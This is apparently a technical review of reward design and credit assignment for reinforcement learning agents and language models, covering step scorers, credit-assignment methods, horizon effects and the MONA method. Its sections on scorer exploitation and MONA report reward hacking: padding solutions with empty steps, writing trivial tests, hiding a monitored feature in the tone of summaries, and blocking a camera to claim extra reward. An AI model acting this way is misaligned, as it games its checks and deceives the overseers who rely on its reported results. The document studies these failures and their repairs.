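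When Liu, Wen and colleagues removed the reward for success and left only the learned reward, the agents made some progress but never completed a task within the 200,000 steps. The model's estimate of the remaining steps can also be wrong when motions look alike. If the arm looks the same reaching for a drawer, four steps from the end, as it does withdrawing, one step from the end, the model learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Giving it several recent frames instead of one would help it distinguish the two.

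TimeRewarder resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't have its guarantee. The model scores pairs of images directly, so the rewards around a loop may not sum to zero.

### Using a vision-language model's judgements as a potential

A vision-language model can compare images without any recording of the task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a model two images from the agent's own attempts, along with a sentence describing the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. They train a small network to assign scores s that agree with these answers. If two images have scores s₁ and s₂, the network's predicted probability that the first is better is

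exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The potential is 0.9 times the score after squashing it to between 0 and 1, which follows their earlier advice on a potential's range.

The vision-language models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% on four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Always choosing the image in the same position would have scored 49.5%. On the Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

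Müller and Kudenko compared their potential-based method with RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score itself to the reward on every step. Each method had five training runs per task. On two tasks, both methods outperformed training with only a reward for success, by similar amounts. On three others, RL-VLM-F hindered the agent, while their method helped. RL-VLM-F rewards the level of the score rather than its change, so its agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a state whose score is mistakenly high.

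On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly. In a separate door-opening test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Labels that were right 60% of the time sped up learning. When every label was wrong, the agent learned more slowly at first but still learned the task.

### How agents exploit a scorer

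Scorers for written reasoning often don't prevent a model from earning more reward by adding useless steps. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer plus the sum of the step scores. The model learned to write long lists of short, empty steps. In one solution, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Find known numbers" scored 0.97. Later steps were single words with low but positive scores, and the total return reached 146.

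In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5 and each step earned up to 1, so a model could gain more from six empty steps scoring 0.9 each than from solving the problem. They also found that, even with a fixed penalty per step, a padded solution could have a higher return than a correct one.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a related failure with a scorer trained on PRM800K. The scorer gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out. When they trained a model on the sum of these scores, it learned to plan without solving the problem, and training collapsed after 25 updates. Another of their models learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer rates each step using only the text so far, so its scores can't reflect whether a solution follows.

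This also happens outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat the same critique. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a result. In both cases, the step rewards rose while the outcome reward fell, so plotting the two separately can reveal the problem early.

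### Repairs

Fixes for written reasoning mostly change how the step scores are combined, because adding them up can reward padding. Suppose a solution has four good steps that score 0.9 each and one mistake that scores 0.2, for a total of 3.8. Adding 20 empty steps that score 0.9 each raises the total to 21.8, while a flawless five-step solution gets 4.5.

Gao and colleagues' first fix, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the flawless solution gets 0 and the faulty one gets −0.7, with or without padding. Their second fix, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores cancel, so the total from any step onwards is that step's own score, and padding no longer adds to the total. Delta subtracts in the opposite direction to Setlur and colleagues' progress reward, and it still gives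 an empty step that scores 0.9 more credit than a useful one that scores 0.7.

Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest step score as the solution's return. The faulty solution gets 0.2 and the flawless one gets 0.9, again regardless of padding. Steps after the lowest-scoring one receive no credit or blame.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark for Gao and colleagues' 1.5B model and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Cheng and colleagues' 7B model.

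| Reward | Gao and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 48.3% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% | about 30% |
| Correct answers and repaired step scores | 31.4% (clipping and Delta) | 53.3% (worst step) |
| Repaired step scores only | – | 49.3% (worst step) |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the repairs prevented the damage but raised the score by less than a point over rewarding correct answers alone. Cheng and colleagues report a larger gain of 5 points, but 4.5 of those come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Their combined reward also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, and AMC23 contributed little to those gains. On another benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

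Judging a solution by its worst step delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. With step scores alone, the model still began to exploit the scorer after 270 updates. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, about 800 of 8,000, kept training stable. Doubling the weight of the step scores made training unstable again in another model, which collapsed after 365 updates. By then, the answer checker had begun to accept long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and the model learned the pattern in only five updates.

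A designer can also limit the scorer's influence. The video-editing project reduced the weight of its step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, just before the point where the exploitation had appeared. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties each step's reward to the final outcome, and its model avoided the repetitive output that two other scorers produced.

*Cliff* (2026) uses a judge to find the first mistake in a failed attempt and can give partial credit for the text before it. This text earns a fraction λ of what text in a correct solution earns, so a long failure could outscore a short success. Correct solutions in the experiments averaged about 30% of the maximum length, so any λ below 0.3 prevents this. The main experiments set λ to 0, which also removes any reward for lengthening a failed attempt.

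### What laboratories have reported

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step, and dropped them. It had earlier used standardised step scores in reinforcement learning to train DeepSeekMath. When Gao and colleagues tested standardised scores, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the training data to 12.4% after five.

DeepSeek tried step scores again early in developing DeepSeek-R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave up because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, and a trained scorer leads to reward hacking and needs a system for retraining it. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a similar problem with a model that scored the helpfulness of responses, where optimizing for the score could reduce performance on complex reasoning.

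Other laboratories have had better results. Setlur's team included researchers from Google Research and Google DeepMind, and OPRL comes from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Alibaba also used a trained scorer in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Math, but it scored complete solutions rather than individual steps.

DeepSeek's objections apply less to agents that use tools. A tool call or a turn is a natural step, so nobody has to decide where one ends. OPRL also retrains its scorer on every batch using only outcomes. Agents may still exploit the scorer, and all successful combinations above kept a reward for the actual result.

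## Dividing the final result among the steps

Many language-model agents train without a step scorer. A program checks whether the agent completed the task, the episode earns a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm must divide that reward among dozens of turns. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this and have tested most of them in three simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to do household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop is the shopping task from the previous section. In ScienceWorld, the agent performs virtual experiments, such as measuring a melting point.

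### The same credit for every turn

Under GRPO, if attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, every token the agent wrote in that attempt gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the task is to put a heated potato on a table, and the agent makes four attempts:

- **A** takes the potato, heats it and puts it on the table.
- **B** opens an empty cupboard first, then does the same.
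- **C** takes the potato and heats it, but then wanders until time runs out.
- **D** never finds the potato.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every token in A and B therefore gets +1, and every token in C and D gets −1. The update encourages the pointless look in the cupboard in B and discourages the correct heating in C. This gets worse on longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

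Some of these errors cancel. Taking the potato gets +1 in A, +1 in B and −1 in C, so the update still favours it. GRPO's credit is noisy but not systematically wrong, so enough attempts would average the noise out. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the noise on ALFWorld. At its peak, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in identical states got a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, and less than 20% of the learning signal remained after the cancellation. Opposite signs slow training, though they aren't a fault in themselves, since the same action can precede a success and a failure.

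### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a second comparison to GRPO. Its method, GiGPO, finds states that occur more than once in a group of attempts, either in different attempts or within one, and compares the discounted returns that followed each action taken there.

In a WebShop example, one agent opens the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same page and eventually fails. If the purchase comes one step after the correct click and γ is 0.95, the returns from the results page are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.857 for opening the second and 0 for clicking "next page". Subtracting the average leaves +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. This ranks the three clicks correctly, but opening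 the second item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from that mistake within a few steps.

GiGPO adds this step advantage to the GRPO advantage. It needs no extra attempts or second model, but it needs states that recur and that a program can recognise as identical. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred throughout training. In open-ended web search, where exact matches are rare, *A²TGPO* (2026) found that GiGPO's gains were marginal. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) replaces exact matching with a weight for how similar two states are. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) also considers how states change when grouping them, to avoid comparing situations that only look alike. It reports improvements of 9.4% and 7.6% on ALFWorld for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

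*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recurring steps differently. It merges steps from different attempts when the recent history, the action and the result all match, and gives every copy the average of their GRPO advantages. If attempts A, B and C, with advantages of +1, +1 and −1, all take the potato in matching situations, each copy of that step gets +0.33. Steps that occur in only one attempt keep their original advantage, so the wandering in C still gets −1.

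The three copies still add up to +1. If they were identical, token for token, averaging would leave a plain policy-gradient update unchanged. Any effect of averaging must therefore come from differences between the copies, such as the reasoning the model wrote before each action, and from details of the algorithm such as clipping. That may be why SALT's gains are smaller than GiGPO's. SALT's gains also depend on having enough attempts to merge. With groups of four instead of eight, plain GRPO did slightly better than SALT.

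### Adding evidence from inside the episode

The methods so far use only the final result, but others also use facts that a program can check along the way. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that can search Wikipedia once before answering a question. The first turn earns 0.2 for a valid search and 0.5 if the results contain the answer. The final turn earns up to 1.5 for the answer, plus a little for formatting.

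Adding these rewards into one total doesn't solve the problem. An agent that searches well but answers wrongly earns 0.7, while one that skips the search and guesses correctly earns 1.5, so GRPO discourages the good search. Zeng and colleagues' method scores the first turn separately, so a good search earns 0.7 and no search earns 0. Their agent made a valid search every time and matched the reference answer exactly in 50% of cases, while the GRPO baselines stopped using the search tool and reached 20–30%. The result is clear, but the task had only two turns.

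*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) offers some evidence that per-step rewards matter more as tasks get longer. After each turn, its search agents receive a reward equal to the change in answer quality. Replacing these rewards with the final score lowered performance by an average of 3.9% on questions that need one fact and 15.2% on questions that need several.

BEACON, a method by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up the right object, and ends a segment of the episode at each one. A turn that comes d steps before its milestone gets 0.95ᵈ times a fixed reward, and turns after the last milestone get nothing. The algorithm subtracts the average reward per turn among all attempts that reached the same milestone from each turn's reward, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

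This comparison leaves out attempts that never reached the milestone. It therefore favours reaching a milestone in fewer turns, and the turns closest to it, but doesn't measure whether the milestone led to success. Removing the GRPO term cut ALFWorld success from 91.4% to 23.4%, because the agent could collect milestones and still fail the task. Without the decay, every turn in a completed segment earns the average, so the segment term disappears. That variant scored 71.8%, about the same as GRPO's 72.8%. The choice of milestones also matters, since random ones gave 74.2%.

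*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents EFCA, a method that needs even less preparation. It scores each action using the environment's replies. "Nothing happens" counts against an action, and "You pick up …" counts in its favour. A run of failed actions, or several turns without visible progress, brings a further penalty. These scores set a weight, and the algorithm multiplies the action's return by that weight before comparing it with others.

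Because the weights multiply the return, a failed episode with a return of 0 gives every turn zero credit, so the heating in C gets no more credit than the wandering. The weights mainly separate useful from useless turns within successful episodes, such as the cupboard in B. The penalty for repetition and the immediate feedback both helped. ALFWorld success was 95.3% with both, 91.0% without the penalty and 91.4% without the feedback. Doubling the penalty from its best value lowered success to 89.9%, which was worse than having no penalty.

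### Splitting the result into shares

A model can also learn to divide the final result. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) collects ten attempts at each training task and trains a second model to give every turn a share, so that the shares in an episode add up to its result. In A, the shares might be 0.3 for taking the potato, 0.4 for heating it and 0.3 for putting it on the table. The model is given only the history up to each turn, so taking and heating the potato still get 0.3 and 0.4 in C, and the wandering has to get −0.7 to bring the total to 0.

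This assumes that the result can be described as a sum of shares. Many divisions give the same total, and Jia and colleagues also had to allow for this in their theorem on fitted rewards. The choice of division matters, since giving every turn an equal or random share did no better than rewarding only the result.

SPA-RL also adds a bonus of 0.5, separate from the sum, for every action the environment can execute. Before discounting, a ten-turn success can earn 6, while a 30-turn failure can earn 15. The bonus creates the survival bias described earlier, although success still rose in the experiments. On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, the agent solved 106, compared with 99 for PPO with only the final reward. It solved 104 with the shares alone and 104 with the bonus alone, so the evidence that the shares themselves help is weak.

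*ATTNSR* (2026) avoids training a second model. When a language model writes, its attention weights record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. AttnSR traces these weights back from the last turn and gives more reward to the turns that later ones relied on. The extra rewards in an episode add up to at most

0.25 × (R − running average of R)

If the average is 0.6, there is 0.10 to distribute after a success and −0.15 after a failure. Attention determines which turns get the reward but not its sign, which depends on the final result. So the heating in C would still get a penalty, perhaps a large one if later turns referred to it often.

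With PPO, AttnSR raised the number of ALFWorld tasks solved from 250 to 266 out of 274. A control whose rewards grew towards the end of the episode solved 253. This suggests that the allocation matters, although the control also lacked a feature that shrinks the rewards when attention is unclear. The differences on WebShop and ScienceWorld were too small to be convincing.

### Which gains hold up

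The table shows success rates with each method's baseline first. HGPO is a successor to GiGPO.

| Method and model size | Baseline | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8 → 86.1% | 56.8 → 67.4% | – |
| SALT, 1.5B | GRPO | 81.8 → 85.2% | 72.2 → 74.7% | – |
| BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8 → 91.4% | 56.8 → 75.6% | 21.1 → 45.3% |
| EFCA, 1.5B | HGPO | 92.0 → 95.3% | 71.5 → 75.9% | – |
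| SPA-RL, 3B | PPO | 73.9 → 79.1% (unseen tasks) | – | – |
| AttnSR, 7B | PPO | 91.2 → 97.1% | 40.2 → 41.0% | 28.6 → 30.9% |

The baseline scores vary as much as the gains. With the same 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GRPO scores 72.8% in Feng and colleagues' experiments, 75.8% in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 77.9% in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) and 81.8% in Li and colleagues' study. PPO scores 54.4% in Feng and colleagues' experiments and 83.5% in Li and colleagues' study. *SAPO* (2026) lists PPO at 93.0% and GRPO at 72.8%. Repeated runs also differ. Feng and colleagues report that GRPO with a 7B model averaged 77.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A new method can look good simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

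GiGPO's gain on ALFWorld has the best support. GiGPO uses the same attempts as GRPO, and *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 371.7 seconds per update for GiGPO and 371.2 for GRPO, with equal peak memory. Feng and colleagues report an overhead of 0.002%, but their timings give about 0.15%. Two other teams' runs also show large gains on ALFWorld, from 75.8% to 85.5% and from 77.9% to 90.9%. The gain on WebShop is less clear. In the second team's runs, GiGPO scored 73.8% and GRPO 71.4%, with standard deviations of about 2 points.

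SALT also adds only 0.15 seconds to an update that takes nearly five minutes. Over three training runs per method, its gains on ALFWorld were 3.4 to 8.0 points, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 5.5. On WebShop, one of its four combinations got worse. Li and colleagues also tested a 32B model on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and shopping apps. They report a gain of 6.7 points on the harder set of tasks in their text, but their table shows a gain of 0.5.

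BEACON's milestones give the agent information that it doesn't get under GRPO, so the large gain can't be attributed to credit assignment alone. BEACON's headline result is 92.9% against 53.5% on "long" ALFWorld tasks, but the scores for GRPO, GiGPO, PPO and GPT-4o on these tasks are identical to those Feng and colleagues report for a single category, placing two objects. Wang, Yan and colleagues therefore seem to have reused earlier results instead of training every method side by side. Huo and colleagues openly reuse published baselines, and they report the same HGPO scores for the 1.5B and 7B models, which makes their reported gain at 7B hard to trust.

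SPA-RL needs ten attempts per task and a second model before the main training, and PPO is not given an equivalent budget. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the right kind of control for such methods, a version of GRPO that uses the same budget for more ordinary attempts. AttnSR uses the same number of attempts as its PPO baseline, but the extra time and memory it needs were not measured, and each method was trained only once. The statistical test (p = 0.002) accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation between training runs.

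The algorithm can also matter as much as the reward. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared PPO with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, on a text game. Adding the same intermediate rewards raised one algorithm's score from 0.35 to 0.55 and lowered the other's from 0.41 to 0.29.

### What the agents do differently

A higher success rate can shorten the average episode even if the agent doesn't solve tasks any faster. With AttnSR, the average ALFWorld episode fell from 19.3 to 15.5 steps, but on the 246 tasks that both agents solved, it rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.0. The overall average fell because there were fewer failed episodes, which lasted more than 100 steps on average. On ScienceWorld, the agent did solve tasks in fewer steps, with the average falling from 11.1 to 7.4 on the 268 tasks that both agents solved. On WebShop, episodes became longer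 without a clear gain in success.

Agents also learn to repeat themselves less. Early in GiGPO's training on ALFWorld, 5.6% of the distinct states in a group of eight attempts appeared at least 50 times, a sign that agents were stuck in loops. By update 75, this had fallen to 3.1%. Feng and colleagues don't give the same figures for GRPO, so ordinary learning may explain some or all of the change. By update 140, most states appeared six to eight times, about once per attempt. By then the agent takes mostly the same actions in every attempt, so it learns little from comparing them.

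Rewards for individual turns change behaviour more directly. SPA-RL's bonus for executable actions raised the proportion of actions that were executable from 90.4% to 93.7%, and using the bonus without dividing the final result among the steps gave 94.2%. Zeng and colleagues' agent kept searching when the baseline agents stopped. To encourage longer searches without rewarding useless ones, *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a capped bonus for tool calls only if the final answer also earns some reward.

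### How long these tasks are

The "long" tasks in this research are fairly short. Wang, Yan and colleagues call an ALFWorld task long if its shortest solution takes more than seven steps. Feng and colleagues stop ALFWorld episodes after 50 steps. The AttnSR agent's median episode took 8 steps on ALFWorld, 7 on WebShop and 10 on ScienceWorld. AppWorld is somewhat harder, with one example task taking 18 steps and some episodes running past 30 turns. Most of the models are also small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

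Within this range, finer credit seems to help more as episodes get longer. SPA-RL completed 25% more tasks than PPO when the tasks took 25 to 29 steps, but fewer when they took under five. The pattern may not continue for tasks of several hundred steps. Two agents that have each made 200 edits to a program will rarely be in exactly the same state, which removes the comparisons that GiGPO relies on. Running the attempts also takes much longer. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours, so eight attempts at one task can take more than 96 hours of agent time. *KLong* describes training on complete episodes as infeasible, and instead starts with a short time limit and raises it in stages.

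## Choosing how far ahead each action is held responsible

When an algorithm divides a result among the steps, an action can earn credit for anything that happens later in the episode. The designer can limit how many later rewards count towards each action by setting the discount factor, a fixed cut-off or the length of the training episodes. This limit can change what the agent learns even if every per-step reward stays the same.

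### One set of rewards, two choices

Suppose a coding agent takes three steps. If it starts by writing tests, its reward is −1 for the first step because of the extra computing time, 0 for the second, and 2 for the third because the tests catch a bug. If it skips the tests, its reward is 0 for every step. With a discount factor of γ, writing the tests has a return of −1 + 2γ², so it is better than skipping them only if γ is above √(1/2), about 0.707.

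| Rewards that count towards the first action | Return from writing tests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | −1 | Skip |
| The first two, in full | −1 | Skip |
| All three, with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | Skip |
| All three, with γ = 0.9 | 0.62 | Write tests |
| All three, in full | 1 | Write tests |

Taking a penalty c now for a reward g that arrives k steps later increases the discounted return only if the discount factor γ exceeds (c/g)^(1/k). For a penalty of 1 and a reward of 2, the threshold is 0.993 when the reward arrives 100 steps later and 0.9993 when it arrives 1,000 steps later.

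The same arithmetic applies if the first action is covering a sensor and the last reward is undeserved. A long horizon lets an agent learn to prepare for cheating as well as for useful work.

### The effective horizon

A long horizon also makes learning harder, though the number of steps is a poor guide to how much harder. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a better measure, based on a simple algorithm that fixes one action at a time:

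1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on one step and repeat.

With T steps per episode and A possible actions, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of practice, which equals T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

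If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, so m has to be enormous and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns 1, H hardly grows with T, and it is just as small if the agent receives the total only at the end. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on whether a good action still raises the average result when the agent plays badly afterwards, and delay alone doesn't make it hard.

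Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, played with three actions. For that horizon, their formula gives about 180 million training steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, as did DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tests its idea on 155 tasks from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, all without randomness and between 10 and 200 steps long. In 104 of them, the best policy was to pick the action with the highest average return under random play. PPO found the best policy for 77% of those tasks and 29% of the others. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

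The effective horizon was less successful at predicting how much reward shaping would help. On 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual effect for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the task's states, which isn't available for a web browser or a software project.

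The idea still helps explain why pretraining matters. The algorithm can replace random play with a pretrained policy, and if that policy usually completes the tasks it starts, the benefit of a good early action is much easier to detect.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Even with plenty of examples of good behaviour, a value-based agent can do poorly over a long horizon because bootstrapping passes errors from one estimate to the next. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal.

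The agents learned from recordings that covered every state evenly, so they didn't need to explore. One used ordinary Q-learning, which looks one step ahead before relying on its next estimate. The other added up 64 recorded rewards first:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶³r₆₄ + γ⁶⁴ · max Q(s₆₄, a)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal passes through thousands of estimates in the one-step method but only about 64 in the multi-step method. As Park and colleagues lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step agent's performance fell faster. Its estimates were about as consistent from one update to the next as the multi-step agent's, but they were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

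Park and colleagues then tried four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. No method solved all the tasks, and every method failed completely on the eight cubes. Increasing the network to 591 million parameters didn't solve the problem either.

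Adding up several rewards before using an estimate helped on many tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that moves towards it helped on a different set of tasks. A method called SHARSA does both. It proposes several subgoals based on the recordings, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses a second policy to reach it. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them all.

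These changes shorten the chain of estimates without making the agent short-sighted, since rewards at the end still count. However, adding up recorded rewards assumes that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over each short stretch. If the person or program that made the recording wasted the next 64 steps, a good first action looks bad. The evidence also concerns methods that bootstrap. Because GRPO doesn't bootstrap, its main difficulty on long tasks is noise in the final result.

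### Raising the time limit in stages

*KLong* trains a language model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning research, using time limits that grow during training. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, and a judge model scores the result against a detailed rubric.

Training starts with fine-tuning on recordings from a stronger model, cut into overlapping pieces that each begin with the paper. This raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733. Reinforcement learning then runs in stages with time limits of two, four and six hours. When time runs out, the judge scores the code written so far, so an unfinished attempt can still earn a reward.

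| Training so far | Score on PaperBench (20 papers) |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Fine-tuning on long recordings | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

The time limit also acts as a horizon. In the two-hour stage, an experiment that would improve the result after five hours earns no reward, and the time spent preparing it may lower the score. Even the six-hour limit is shorter than the fine-tuned agent's average run of 8.9 hours.

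Reinforcement learning added 6.67 points in total, compared with 17.29 from fine-tuning on the long recordings. The results don't show how much of the 6.67 came from raising the limit gradually, because there is no comparison with an agent trained for as long with a six-hour limit throughout. Gains on other tasks were small. Software issues solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 304 to 314 out of 500, and tasks solved on Terminal-Bench Hard rose from 7 to 8 out of 48.

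### Crediting each action only with its own reward

Some designers shorten the horizon to make an agent safer. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind reduce it to one step, so rewards from later steps never count towards an action. Instead, an overseer (a person or a model) judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this judgement immediately as an extra reward.

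| Training | What the action at step i should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the end of the episode |
| MONA | rᵢ + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

In the three-step example, writing the tests has an immediate reward of −1. If the overseer expects the tests to be useful and gives an approval of 1.5, the total is 0.5 and the agent learns to write them. The reward of 2 at the end does not affect that choice. In practice, the algorithm collects complete episodes, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and then trains as usual.

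Step rewards alone don't stop an agent from accepting a lower score now to set up an exploit later. In ordinary training, even with a process reward model, an action can also get credit for the later scores it makes possible.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both agents the same rewards. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

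In the first, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 updates, the agent with ordinary training had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting function also raised the reward by 0.016.

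Over ten training runs per method, the MONA agent received lower rewards than the ordinarily trained agent but wrote better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests. MONA's reward for the first step depended only on the quality of the tests the agent wrote, so the agent gained nothing by making the second step easier. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

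In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

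The agent with ordinary training exceeded this limit without alerting the monitor. Its summaries described applicants of one nationality more negatively, and it then based its decisions on the tone of those summaries. Changing the nationality on an otherwise identical application sharply lowered its score. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

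The third environment was a four-by-four grid where the agent pushed boxes into a hole. The agent received 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to deliver one box, but it could block the camera with one box and then deliver both. If the intended route took 10 steps and the exploit took 25, their returns would be 0.90 and 1.75.

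With an accurate overseer and a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box, but with a longer horizon it learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from the original project's released data for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% under MONA.

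Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour earns the most reward, since the agent was already using the exploit and can't have stopped merely because it failed to discover it.

### Why exploits within one step remain

Blocking the camera brings an immediate penalty of 0.01, and the overseer sees no reason to approve of it. The reward for the second box comes later, so it can't make up for the penalty. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the exploit, as long as they don't reward its first step.

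Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still get more approval by making a poor action look good, for example with a persuasive explanation. In the programming task, some agents wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. MONA does not discourage this, because it takes only one step, but the penalty for long programs did.

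Step size therefore matters a lot. An overseer can check a single command fairly easily, but a step that consists of a complete program may contain a whole exploit. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

The overseer also has to judge an action by its expected consequences, without observing the real ones. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a frozen model made from it, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. This rules out scoring steps by how often sampled continuations succeed.

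MONA also can't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a longer exploit. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that each step of an exploit might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent that has acquired its own goals might also take an action that commits it to a longer plan, even though training didn't reward this.

### The cost of relying on foresight

If the overseer in the three-step example sees no use for the tests and gives an approval of 0, writing them earns −1 and the agent learns to skip them. The later reward of 2 never changes this decision, even if it appears in every recorded episode that includes tests. Ordinary training would correct the overseer's mistake.

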